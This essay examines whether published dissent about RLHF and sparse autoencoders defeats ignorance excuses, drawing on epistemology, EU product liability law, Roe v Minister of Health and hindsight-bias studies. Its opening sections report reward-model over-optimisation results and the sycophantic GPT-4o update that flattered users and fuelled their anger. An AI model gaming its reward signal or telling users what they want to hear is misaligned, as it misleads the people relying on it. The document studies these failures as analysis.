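Six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three of the company's researchers published the most careful study of over-optimisation up to that point, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They wanted to trace the whole rise and fall in quality as optimisation increased, which would have required far more human judgements than they could afford. They therefore used InstructGPT's reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true measure of quality, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those smaller models.

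One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the starting model with a quantity called KL divergence, which here equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true score follows a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty above. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, and at d = α/β the optimised answers are no better than the starting model's. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

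Larger reward models and more training data improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. The drift penalty stopped the policy from moving as far, but for any given distance the true score was no better than without the penalty. Using it was therefore much like ending the training early, which is still a real protection if somebody knows when to stop. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the penalty result might depend on their settings.

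The study shows what OpenAI's researchers knew, and two of its three authors, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. It does not show that ChatGPT itself was over-optimised, because no people judged the answers and the reward models that the policies optimised were all smaller than InstructGPT's.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT*, lists wordiness among the model's limitations and attributes it partly to "well-known over-optimization issues" and partly to trainers' preference for longer answers. The references under the Japanese version of the post include both the 2020 summarisation paper and the study by Gao and colleagues. The bias towards length that Stiennon and colleagues had measured in 2020 was now a fault in a public product, and OpenAI acknowledged the fault on the day of release.

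### Sycophancy

Direct evidence about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, came slightly later. On 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models questions from imaginary users who had described their own opinions. On questions about philosophy and about language research, the largest model's answer matched the user's view more than 90 per cent of the time.

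However, models trained without human feedback were about as sycophantic as those trained with it. Perez and colleagues concluded that RLHF did not remove sycophancy and might encourage models to keep it. Their results are therefore weak evidence that RLHF had created the problem.

Casper, Davies and 30 co-authors collected the known objections to RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (July 2023). They sorted the problems into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and separated the ones that better engineering might solve from the ones that RLHF could not solve by itself. They also noted that little public work had organised the method's flaws. After this survey, a developer could no longer say that the criticism was too scattered to find.

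In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in the preference data. They used 23 features, such as whether an answer agreed with the user's beliefs, to describe pairs of answers from a public Anthropic data set, then fitted a simple statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. The model was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. All else being equal, people favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a language model on such choices can therefore reward it for agreeing with people even when they are wrong.

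### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began to withdraw the update, and it explained what had happened in two posts. According to the more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

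The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, much as Sharma and colleagues had found with people's choices in 2023.

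Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour had prohibited sycophancy since February. The company gave more weight to the evaluation and user-trial results than to the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

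The testers' remarks were private, so they don't count as published dissent, but they are better evidence than any paper of what information the decision-makers had. Anyone who had read Perez and colleagues or Sharma and colleagues would have known that a test for sycophancy was possible and worth running. Those papers also gave OpenAI grounds to distrust the favourable user trial, since people may like a sycophantic model because it agrees with them.

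Research from 2026 makes it harder to tell how much people's preferences are to blame. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human choices, accounting for whether the user's claim deserved agreement. People preferred the more validating answer somewhat more often on average, but ties were common and the strength of the preference varied between collections. Many of the largest differences occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found small differences in the same direction across four data sets.

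*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that models imitate at an earlier stage of training. The researchers identified a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, then measured how strongly the training texts pointed in that direction. Both kinds of data did so to a similar degree, and the preference data scored higher only for the model OLMo 3.

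These findings fit the 2022 result that models could be sycophantic without human feedback. They do not rule out RLHF as a cause, because strong enough training can amplify a slight bias in the choices, and OpenAI attributed the sycophancy of its own update to a combination of reward signals. But a critic can no longer treat the 2023 paper as a full explanation of why chatbots flatter people.

### What the backers answered

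Paul Christiano, who led the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended it in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had expected simple versions of the method to run into trouble, and possibly to be unworkable, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of what a model does and because a model might behave well only until it could do serious damage. He saw RLHF as a first step towards methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. Researchers could hardly build those methods before they could train a model on human judgements.

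The earlier papers support this explanation, though it was given five years later and may owe something to hindsight. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the results, and suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems.

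Christiano also answered the complaint that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. He thought the effect was small, partly because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. That answer weakens the complaint, but it also weakens the case for RLHF as a way to improve products. Stiennon and colleagues had not been able to settle how the two methods compared, because they could not afford to collect a comparable quantity of high-quality examples for a model to imitate. Christiano's main argument still holds, since he valued RLHF mostly for what researchers could build on it. He also rejected the idea that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment.

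Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, challenged the pessimists more directly in March 2023, in a response to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. He compared training with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced people who use contraception. Pope replied that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them care about it directly, whereas language models learn about human values from their training text. He also expected methods like RLHF to keep working as new kinds of models appeared, with no more than ordinary engineering problems. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 5 per cent.

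Pope's arguments bear on Cotra's long-term warning more than on over-optimisation or flattery. He advised preventing one kind of bad behaviour by not rewarding it, which is sensible if people can recognise it. The judges in the grasping experiment could not recognise the bad behaviour they were rewarding, and neither could the users who approved of the GPT-4o update.

Critics had also made predictions that turned out wrong. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. But the 2017 paper reported that, for one Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25.

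Another case is still in dispute. Older warnings about AI often featured a machine that carries out a wish literally and misses what the person meant. Chatbots trained with human feedback usually understand what people mean, and Matthew Barnett argued in October 2023 that this should count against the people who had given those warnings. Yudkowsky and others replied that they had doubted whether an advanced AI's makers could get it to act on human values, not whether it would understand them. Some researchers also credit chatbots' understanding mostly to the human writing that models learn from before any feedback.

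A different method might not have avoided the main fault. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a reward model.

### Which defence is left, and for which decision

When Christiano and colleagues began their experiments, people had been warning for decades that machines might pursue badly specified objectives, as Norbert Wiener did in 1960. But nobody had seen how this particular method would fail at such a scale, and trying it took very few resources. Both points defend the decision to try it, although the researchers hardly need the first, since concern about badly specified objectives was one of their reasons for doing the work.

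By January 2022, the bet could no longer be defended on the grounds that over-optimisation was unknown, because InstructGPT's developers had already measured it and were trying to limit it. That defence still partly held for sycophancy, which Cotra had predicted but nobody had yet demonstrated in a model trained on human feedback. There is a strong case that the bet was reasonable, because the measured benefits were large, the training took little additional computing, and the developers published the faults they knew about.

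OpenAI can't plead ignorance of over-optimisation in the case of ChatGPT, because it called the problem well known. It could still defend the launch as reasonable, but that defence is harder to assess. A public chatbot reaches far more people than an API, and OpenAI's papers report what contractors preferred, not what the company expected to happen when millions of people used the product. The paper by Perez and colleagues counts against later decisions to expand the use of RLHF, but not against the launch.

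The only ignorance defence left for the GPT-4o update is that nobody had identified this version as sycophantic before its release. That is probably true, but OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy, even though Perez and colleagues had published a way to do so more than two years earlier. OpenAI did not offer the reasonableness defence for the release. It continued to use RLHF, and a critic who wants to condemn that choice needs evidence about the alternatives, which one failed update does not provide.

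## The view that available dissent defeats the excuse

Suppose that, contrary to the company's own account, nobody at OpenAI had heard of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Many people would still think the staff should have known about it and would not accept their ignorance as an excuse. Philosophers and lawyers have both developed this view, and have had to decide how much of the published record a person should be expected to know.

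### Evidence that everyone else has

In *Thought, Selections*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1973) imagined the assassination of a political leader. A reporter sees it and gets the true story into his newspaper. The leader's associates, who fear a coup, announce on national television that the bullet killed a secret service agent instead. Jill reads the newspaper but misses the broadcast. Her belief that the leader is dead is true, and so is everything she assumes about how the story reached the paper. Harman still denies that she knows the leader is dead, because he finds it implausible that she should know simply because she lacks the evidence everyone else has from the broadcast.

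In another version of the story, a saboteur cuts the wire to the transmitter, so only the conspirators in the studio hear the announcement. Harman thinks Jill does know in this version. The false announcement exists in both versions, so contrary evidence doesn't count against a person merely because it exists. Harman admitted that he could not state a rule for when contrary evidence does count.

He found some support for his view in scientific practice. He wrote that good scientists try to make sure they aren't overlooking relevant evidence, and that they accept a conclusion only if they have some reason to think no undiscovered evidence would undermine it. By this standard, a team that never looked for criticism of its method has a gap in its reasoning, even if none existed.

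However, Jill's case doesn't transfer directly to a failed research bet. Her belief was true, and the evidence she missed was misleading. When a method fails, the belief that it would work was false, so nobody *knew* it would work, whatever they had read. A critic needs to show that the backers' belief was unjustified, whereas Harman thought Jill's true belief was justified but fell short of knowledge.

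Other philosophers have made the stronger claim. A defeater is information that removes the justification for a belief. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey counted as defeaters both the doubts and beliefs a person has and those she ought to have, and called the second kind normative defeaters. A driver who sees an oil warning light may have no doubts about her engine, but she ought to have some, so she isn't justified in believing that the engine is fine. The driver has seen the light, whereas someone who hasn't read a paper lacks the evidence as well as the doubt, so a critic also has to explain why she ought to have read it.

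### What a role requires

Sanford Goldberg (2017) argues in *Should have known* that a person should have known a fact if she does not know it and other people have, or would have, legitimate expectations about her knowledge that she could meet only by knowing it. These expectations can come from her role in a legitimate social practice or from moral and epistemic standards that apply to everyone.

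*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* (Mona Simion, 2024) illustrates the view with a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because she has missed the widely available evidence that bacteria cause them. People expect doctors to keep up with research, so on Goldberg's view her belief is unjustified, even if it fits everything she has read. Her patients need not have heard of the bacteria. Goldberg allows that it is enough for them to expect her to inquire responsibly, provided that doing so would have led her to the fact.

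Applied to a research bet, the argument has three steps:

1. People who commit others' money or safety to a method have a duty to know its serious published faults.
2. The dissent in question was among the things that this duty required them to know.
3. Therefore, not having read the dissent does not excuse them.

The duty is easiest to defend for a company that releases a chatbot, because users can't inspect the training and have to rely on the company. It is much weaker for a few researchers trying out a new kind of autoencoder, because hardly anyone depends on them and they may be the first people able to find its faults. The duty therefore grows as a bet expands, which is another reason to establish the date of the decision before looking for dissent.

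It is easiest to tell whether the duty covered a piece of dissent when the dissent came from the method's own developers. Anyone who adopted sparse autoencoders because of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues could be expected to have read in it that the reconstructions lost information. The duty less clearly covered the November 2023 forum post about film reviews.

Even when all three steps hold, a backer can still dispute the dissent's credibility or fall back on the reasonableness defence.

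### Where the duty to read stops

Someone could object that such a duty has no limit. A researcher who read every preprint, thesis and forum post about a method would have no time left to work on it, and a critic who searches later, knowing the outcome, can nearly always find something that a researcher missed.

Goldberg's account requires a person to know only what others can legitimately expect her to know. It isn't enough that she could have found something out, or that her colleagues usually would have. Goldberg points out that most footballers run fast, but the rules of football don't entitle anyone to expect it of them. Similarly, many SAE researchers may have followed the forum out of interest without being obliged to.

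Matthew Benton, in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, doubts that this settles where the limit lies. He imagines a professor who has always returned her reviews of journal submissions within a week, because she agrees to review only those she has time for. People who know this reasonably expect her next review within a week, but she breaks no rule if it is late. Goldberg agrees that such predictions create no duty. Benton asks what turns an expectation into a duty. That is hard to answer for alignment research, which has no licensing body or agreed reading list.

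Another objection, from Simion, is that if a community's practices determine what its members can expect of one another, bad practices can produce bad expectations. Her example is a society that habitually distrusts people who report sexual assault. She argues that on Goldberg's account, members of that society could end up entitled to disregard such reports, which is plainly wrong. The same reasoning could excuse researchers who neglect outside critics or difficult comparisons, if nobody in their field expects them to do otherwise. Most early work judged SAEs by indirect measures, so a researcher who did the same in 2023 was doing what the field expected.

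A critic can answer by appealing to the standards that Goldberg thinks apply to everyone. Researchers in any empirical field should compare a new method with a simple rival, whatever their immediate colleagues do. This reply works well when the complaint is that a team failed to run a test, but it is less helpful for deciding which publications the team had to read, because general standards of inquiry aren't about particular journals or forums.

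### Unjustified, but not always to blame

Goldberg has also tried to say how much unread evidence weakens the justification for a belief. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Evidence You Should Have Had* (2016), he set two upper limits on that justification. A belief can be no better justified than the person's own evidence makes it, and no better justified than it would be if she also had the evidence she should have had.

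If justification behaves like a probability, which is how Benton tests the idea, the lower of the two limits applies:

justified confidence in p ≤ min[ P(p | E), P(p | E and U) ]

Here p is the belief, E is the evidence the person has and U is the evidence she should have had. Suppose the evidence a team has read supports 60 per cent confidence that sparse features will improve a classifier, and a negative result it should have read would have reduced this to 40 per cent. The team is then justified in at most 40 per cent confidence. If the unread result would instead have raised the figure to 80 per cent, the limit stays at 60 per cent, because the team cannot count supporting evidence it had not read.

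Goldberg calls the resulting doctrine Epistemic Strict Liability. It applies no matter why the person expected the missing evidence to be harmless. Even if a trusted colleague had assured the team that the critics had found nothing of interest, the team would still lack justification.

Benton finds some consequences odd. If the unread result has already lowered the limit to 40, reading it seems to change nothing, although bad news normally makes people less justified in their optimism. He also describes someone sitting in a pub with Blake who has an unread message on her phone that places Blake in the park. Perhaps she should have read it, but she still knows where Blake is. Unread evidence therefore matters less when the evidence in hand is very good. This exception seldom helps the backers of a research bet, who commit before the evidence is that good.

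The doctrine is contested more generally. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, calls it a minority view, though he argues that Harman's compromise, in which Jill loses knowledge but keeps her justification, is not a stable alternative. Evidentialists reject the doctrine because they hold that justification depends only on the evidence a person has. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* defends them by arguing that there is a better way to reach the desirable verdicts about people who inquire irresponsibly. For instance, one could say that the doctor's belief fits her evidence but that she was at fault in how she gathered it. A critic of a research bet can accept either description, because in both something went wrong before the team made its decision.

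Goldberg insists that someone who should have known a fact isn't necessarily to blame for not knowing it. Benton quotes him as saying that people who fail to meet legitimate expectations are blameworthy "unless excused". Goldberg also accepts that a person may have had no reasonable way to find out what she should have known. If a supervisor wrongly tells a junior researcher that he has checked the literature, she may have an unjustified belief but a complete excuse for it.

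The other extreme is what the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams calls affected ignorance, in which people avoid learning something because it suits them not to know. Such ignorance makes them more blameworthy. Both the junior researcher and someone who deliberately avoided the dissent could truthfully say they never read it, so a critic can't tell from the publication dates which of them to blame.

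### The producer who is presumed to know

Product liability law has a rule that resembles Epistemic Strict Liability, although it determines who pays, not what anyone was justified in believing. Under a 1985 European directive, the producer of a defective product must compensate anyone the product injures, even if the producer was not negligent. The exception is the development risks defence, which frees the producer from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect when the product went into circulation.

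The exception was controversial from the start. Marie-Ève Arbour explains in *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence* (2014) that the directive let member states leave it out and hold producers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. She contrasts the European defence, which depends on the state of knowledge itself, with a similar defence in negligence law, which depends on the risks a producer could foresee.

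The European Court of Justice considered this distinction in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997. The British version of the defence referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission argued that this wording allowed courts to consider how a reasonable producer would behave, and so turned strict liability back into negligence. According to *Commission v UK*, a summary by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, the Court rejected the complaint because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the law that way.

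The Commission lost the case, but the Court interpreted the directive strictly. Usual industry practice and what a particular producer knew are both irrelevant. The law presumes that the producer knew the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced research. The only concession is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time.

Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, had identified the state of knowledge with the most advanced research, not with majority opinion. In his view, a risk was no longer unforeseeable once even one isolated researcher had warned of the defect, since the history of science contains isolated opinions that everyone later accepted. However, he thought that where a warning came from, its language and the journal's circulation all affected whether a producer could have learned of it. He took up the Commission's example of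 an academic in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese, in a local journal that never leaves the region, and concluded that it would be unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for missing it.

By this test, the November 2023 post was accessible because it was in English, free to read and on a forum that DeepMind's researchers used. It would not matter that readers gave it a low score or that its author was a trainee. A backer would have to argue that the post did not reveal the relevant defect, which is a reasonable argument given how small the models were. Negligence law is more forgiving, as English courts showed in Roe v Minister of Health and in the Crawford case, in which a patient sued over an anaesthetist who had missed a recent article.

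The law can be this strict because its purpose is to decide who bears the cost of an injury. Arbour quotes Tesauro's explanation that the defence divides risk fairly between the injured person and the producer, who bears only quantifiable risks. Presuming that a producer knows the literature therefore implies no criticism of anyone's character. The presumption also depends on there being a victim who would otherwise go uncompensated. When an interpretability method disappoints, its backers usually lose time and money, but nobody has to be compensated for that, so there is less reason to presume that they had read everything accessible.

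A chatbot that harms someone is much closer to the cases the law was made for. A new directive, 2024/2853, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the development risks defence and the objective standard, under which courts consider the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than what the company actually knew. Member states can still depart from the defence under certain conditions.

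The directive also explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The relevant date can be later than under the old rules. A manufacturer has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product reached the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control, and a company can keep that control by supplying software updates. So if a critic publishes a serious fault in a chatbot a year after launch, and the developer is still updating the model, the developer can't rely on what was in print at launch.

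The new rules cannot apply to the 2025 GPT-4o update. They allow claims for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data, but not merely for bad advice from a flattering model.

### Reasons not to look

A court applying the development risks defence doesn't need to ask why a producer missed the research, but the reason matters a great deal for blame. In 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed a reason in the case of research that people had justified as alignment work although it also made AI systems more capable, including much of the work on RLHF. He argued that incentives inside AI companies had encouraged motivated reasoning, in which people favour arguments for what they already want to do.

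The researchers Ngo criticised had often defended a project by comparing its expected effects with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Almost any project helps in some imaginable future, and Ngo thinks that money, prestige and closeness to power influenced which futures people found convincing. He believes that their colleagues, who might have corrected them, were too afraid of criticising powerful people and too willing to assume good faith.

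One of Ngo's examples is the argument that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and so slow later, more dangerous progress. This works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, limits progress later. Ngo claims that people used the argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, until hardly anything remained that could limit progress.

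Ngo's most direct evidence of how dissent was treated comes from his own conduct. While writing, he reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He had read the post, so he could not have pleaded ignorance, and by his own account he was reacting more to its likely consequences than to its argument. This is one person's recollection of his motives, but it is more credible than a similar accusation against somebody else because he is admitting his own fault.

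In the discussion under Ngo's post, a researcher who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team also described WebGPT, a project to let a language model look things up online. Some colleagues had justified the project by saying it would make the model more honest, and the researcher remembered telling everyone involved that this was obviously a poor justification. If so, they heard an objection and went ahead, but they may have had an answer to it.

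Other readers thought Ngo had overestimated the role of motives. One argued that sincere disagreement explains more, because people began from very different assumptions in a field where little is settled. Another pointed out that many of the people Ngo criticised had accepted that faster progress was bad in itself but thought other benefits outweighed it. To show that they had reasoned badly by their own standards, Ngo would have to estimate the harm from faster progress, which he had declined to do. Someone else replied that, whatever the total harm, people lose credibility when they promise to advance alignment more than capabilities, then mostly advance capabilities and start to talk about the value of having influence.

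Critics have incentives too. A reader told Ngo that his contrarian posts had brought him a good deal of status, and Ngo accepted elsewhere in the discussion that people should be more sceptical of his advice because of the money and prestige he had gained at OpenAI. Ngo had also cited a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, as evidence that Dario Amodei, who led that work at OpenAI, was unwilling to hold back even research that would obviously speed up AI. He had to withdraw the example after readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had inferred a motive from the paper's publication, and a critic who infers one from an unanswered objection could be wrong in the same way.

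Incentives also affect how much dissent gets published. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, recalled that the company monitored employees' public statements and blocked or edited any that might cause controversy. If that is accurate, the people who knew most about a method's faults were sometimes the least free to publish them, and the published dissent understates the doubts that decision-makers could have heard from colleagues.

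## The view that dissent found afterwards proves little

The standard in negligence law is what a careful person would have known at the time, which is more lenient than the product liability rule that presumes a producer knows all the accessible research. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales gave a famous warning against hindsight in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Someone defending a failed research bet can use the court's reasoning to argue that a document that looks damning now may have given a careful reader little reason to worry when it appeared.

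### Two patients in 1947

On 13 October 1947 Cecil Roe and Albert Woolley had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield. The anaesthetist, Malcolm Graham, injected a drug called nupercaine into each man's spine, and both men were permanently paralysed from the waist down.

The drug came in sealed glass ampoules. The outside of the glass wasn't sterile, so a needle that touched it could carry an infection into the spine. To prevent this, the hospital's senior anaesthetist had begun soaking the ampoules in the disinfectant phenol, for twenty minutes in a strong solution and then for at least twelve hours in a weaker one. Graham thought about the method for some time before he adopted it. He knew phenol would be very dangerous in the spine, so he inspected every ampoule for cracks.

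The trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. Perhaps one part phenol solution had got in for every five parts nupercaine, which was enough to destroy nerves but left enough nupercaine for the anaesthetic to work.

No British publication warned of this danger until Professor Macintosh's textbook in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". A court would probably find a hospital negligent if it went on soaking ampoules after the textbook's warning, but competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know of the risk.

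The court did not excuse Graham simply because he was ignorant. Lord Justice Morris said that the court had to consider what Graham ought reasonably to have known, and therefore the medical literature of the time. The judges thus agreed with people who think that available dissent can defeat an excuse, but differed from them over how much of the literature a careful doctor had to know.

The precaution Graham missed was already in print. American publications had mentioned colouring phenol, and some hospitals dyed theirs so darkly that a leak would show. Graham's own barrister conceded that a dark dye would probably have revealed the leak. But Graham had never heard of the precaution, and the only British paper on soaking that anyone could trace did not mention it. Lord Justice Somervell pointed out that Graham needed only to say a sentence to a nurse, and would have had every motive to do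 so if he had thought it might prevent an injury. Somervell treated the ease of the precaution as a sign that Graham really did not know, although in hindsight it makes the omission look worse.

Denning also argued that if courts held doctors liable for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more about their own safety than about their patients and would stop trying new things. The equivalent in research would be a field where nobody dares to try a method that has a published critic. That would be a loss, but critics of a research bet usually want an admission of error, which deters people much less than a claim for damages.

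*Roe* does not protect people who carry on after a clear warning. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update more than two years after Perez and colleagues published a way to test for sycophancy, so it was more like a hospital that still soaked ampoules after 1951.

The cause of the accident is in doubt. Thirty years after the verdict, Graham said he believed the needles or syringes had become contaminated during sterilisation. It later emerged that someone may have left descaling liquid in the sterilising pan that day instead of replacing it with water. If so, the 1951 warning was about a different fault from the one that injured the two men. A critic looking for early warnings first has to decide what went wrong, and experts still disagree about that for sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

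### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students at two Israeli universities read short descriptions of real but unfamiliar events, including a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. Each group read about a different outcome, so three of the four sentences were false.

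In one run, students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57 per cent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who had read an outcome rated it more probable than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

A critic of an old decision has to work out how things looked to somebody else, and Fischhoff also tested how well people do this. He asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Being told an outcome still raised their estimates by 8.7 points. When he asked another 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, the increase was 9.2 points.

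These experiments have been replicated with mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. One of the failures dates from 2025. However, the evidence for hindsight bias does not come only from Fischhoff's students. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cited similar findings among surgeons, nurses and voters.

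Kamin and Rachlinski then tested how the bias affects blame. They gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. If ice or debris got stuck under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year to raise the bridge, and a flood would cost about $1 million. The students had to apply a formula that American lawyers use for negligence, in which a precaution is required if

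B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. Here the city needed an operator only if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

Some students heard the evidence as if at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. Of these 25 students, 6 (24 per cent) voted to hire one. The others heard it as if at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 29 of the 51 (57 per cent) still held the city liable.

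A fairly small bias can cause a change that large when the decision was close. Many of the students estimated the probability at either 5 or 15 per cent, on opposite sides of the cut-off, so a shift of a few points could reverse someone's verdict. A backer can therefore argue that hindsight is most dangerous in disputes about close decisions, as many research bets are.

The experiment doesn't show which group was right. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. If so, the planners were too relaxed, and knowing about the flood corrected that error. A trial also encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. But a city that made the choice most people would have made beforehand would still probably have lost in court.

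### Outcome bias

Even a critic who gets the probabilities right may judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by telling twenty students the odds and asking them to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor recommended a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 per cent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

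Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no but still rated the successful decisions higher. A much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), found a stronger effect among 692 people recruited online. The effect appeared even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

Another of the 1988 experiments more closely resembles a choice between research methods. Forty students used a scale from −30 to 30 to rate people's choices between gambles and sure amounts of money. One man took a certain $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. The students rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, so they marked him down for the success of an option he had rejected. Critics of the investment in SAEs risk the same mistake when they cite the later success of linear probes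 on the same tasks, although some evidence that probes worked well was available in 2023.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant, though. Baron and Hershey told students everything that the decision-maker knew, so the students had no legitimate reason to consider the outcome. Outside the laboratory, people judging a decision often don't know what the decision-maker knew. In that case, a bad outcome is some evidence that the warning signs were strong or the thinking was poor. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for not considering this use of outcomes systematically.

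A research bet's failure is usually weak evidence that it was chosen carelessly, because careful teams often fail too. Suppose 70 per cent of carefully chosen bets fail, compared with 90 per cent of careless ones, and a critic initially thinks a particular bet is equally likely to be either kind. Learning that it failed should raise the critic's estimate of the chance that it was careless from 50 to about 56 per cent.

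### Signals and noise

The historical argument for distrusting old warnings comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962), which examines why the United States was unprepared for Japan's attack on its fleet in December 1941 despite having so many warnings. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes her conclusion that the failure was "not for want of the relevant materials".

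Wohlstetter argued that the signals that mattered were mixed with noise, meaning information that pointed elsewhere or turned out to be irrelevant. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that signals are much easier to separate from noise after the event, when everyone knows which disaster they were about. Beforehand, she wrote, the same signal is obscure and fits several conflicting interpretations. Fischhoff says in *Judgment and Decision Making* that her book strongly influenced his work on hindsight. He credits her with showing how hindsight bias led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals obscured by noise.

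Applied to alignment research, the argument is that a critic misjudges what a team saw. The team saw a negative result among enthusiastic papers, other complaints that came to nothing, and faults that were soon fixed, while the critic already knows about the failure it seems to predict. Cunningham and colleagues' perplexity figure, for example, looks more like a warning now than it did in 2023, when readers could take it for an engineering problem.

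The comparison has limits because a diplomatic message has to be interpreted, whereas a published critique of a method usually states what its author thinks is wrong. When Stiennon and colleagues reported that stronger training against a reward model made summaries worse, readers didn't need hindsight to understand what they meant, though it might still have been hard to tell how serious the problem would become.

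Wohlstetter's argument only partly excuses a bet's backers, because she also thought that people had to accept uncertainty and make plans that would work despite it. A research team that can't tell which of its critics is right can still run inexpensive comparisons before it commits most of its people to the method. It is fair to ask whether the team did so, even if every individual warning was ambiguous.

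### Can a dated document cure hindsight?

Critics can reply that they don't have to reconstruct what people thought, because they have a dated document. The November 2023 forum post reported that sparse features had made worse classifiers, and nothing that happened in 2025 changed its wording.

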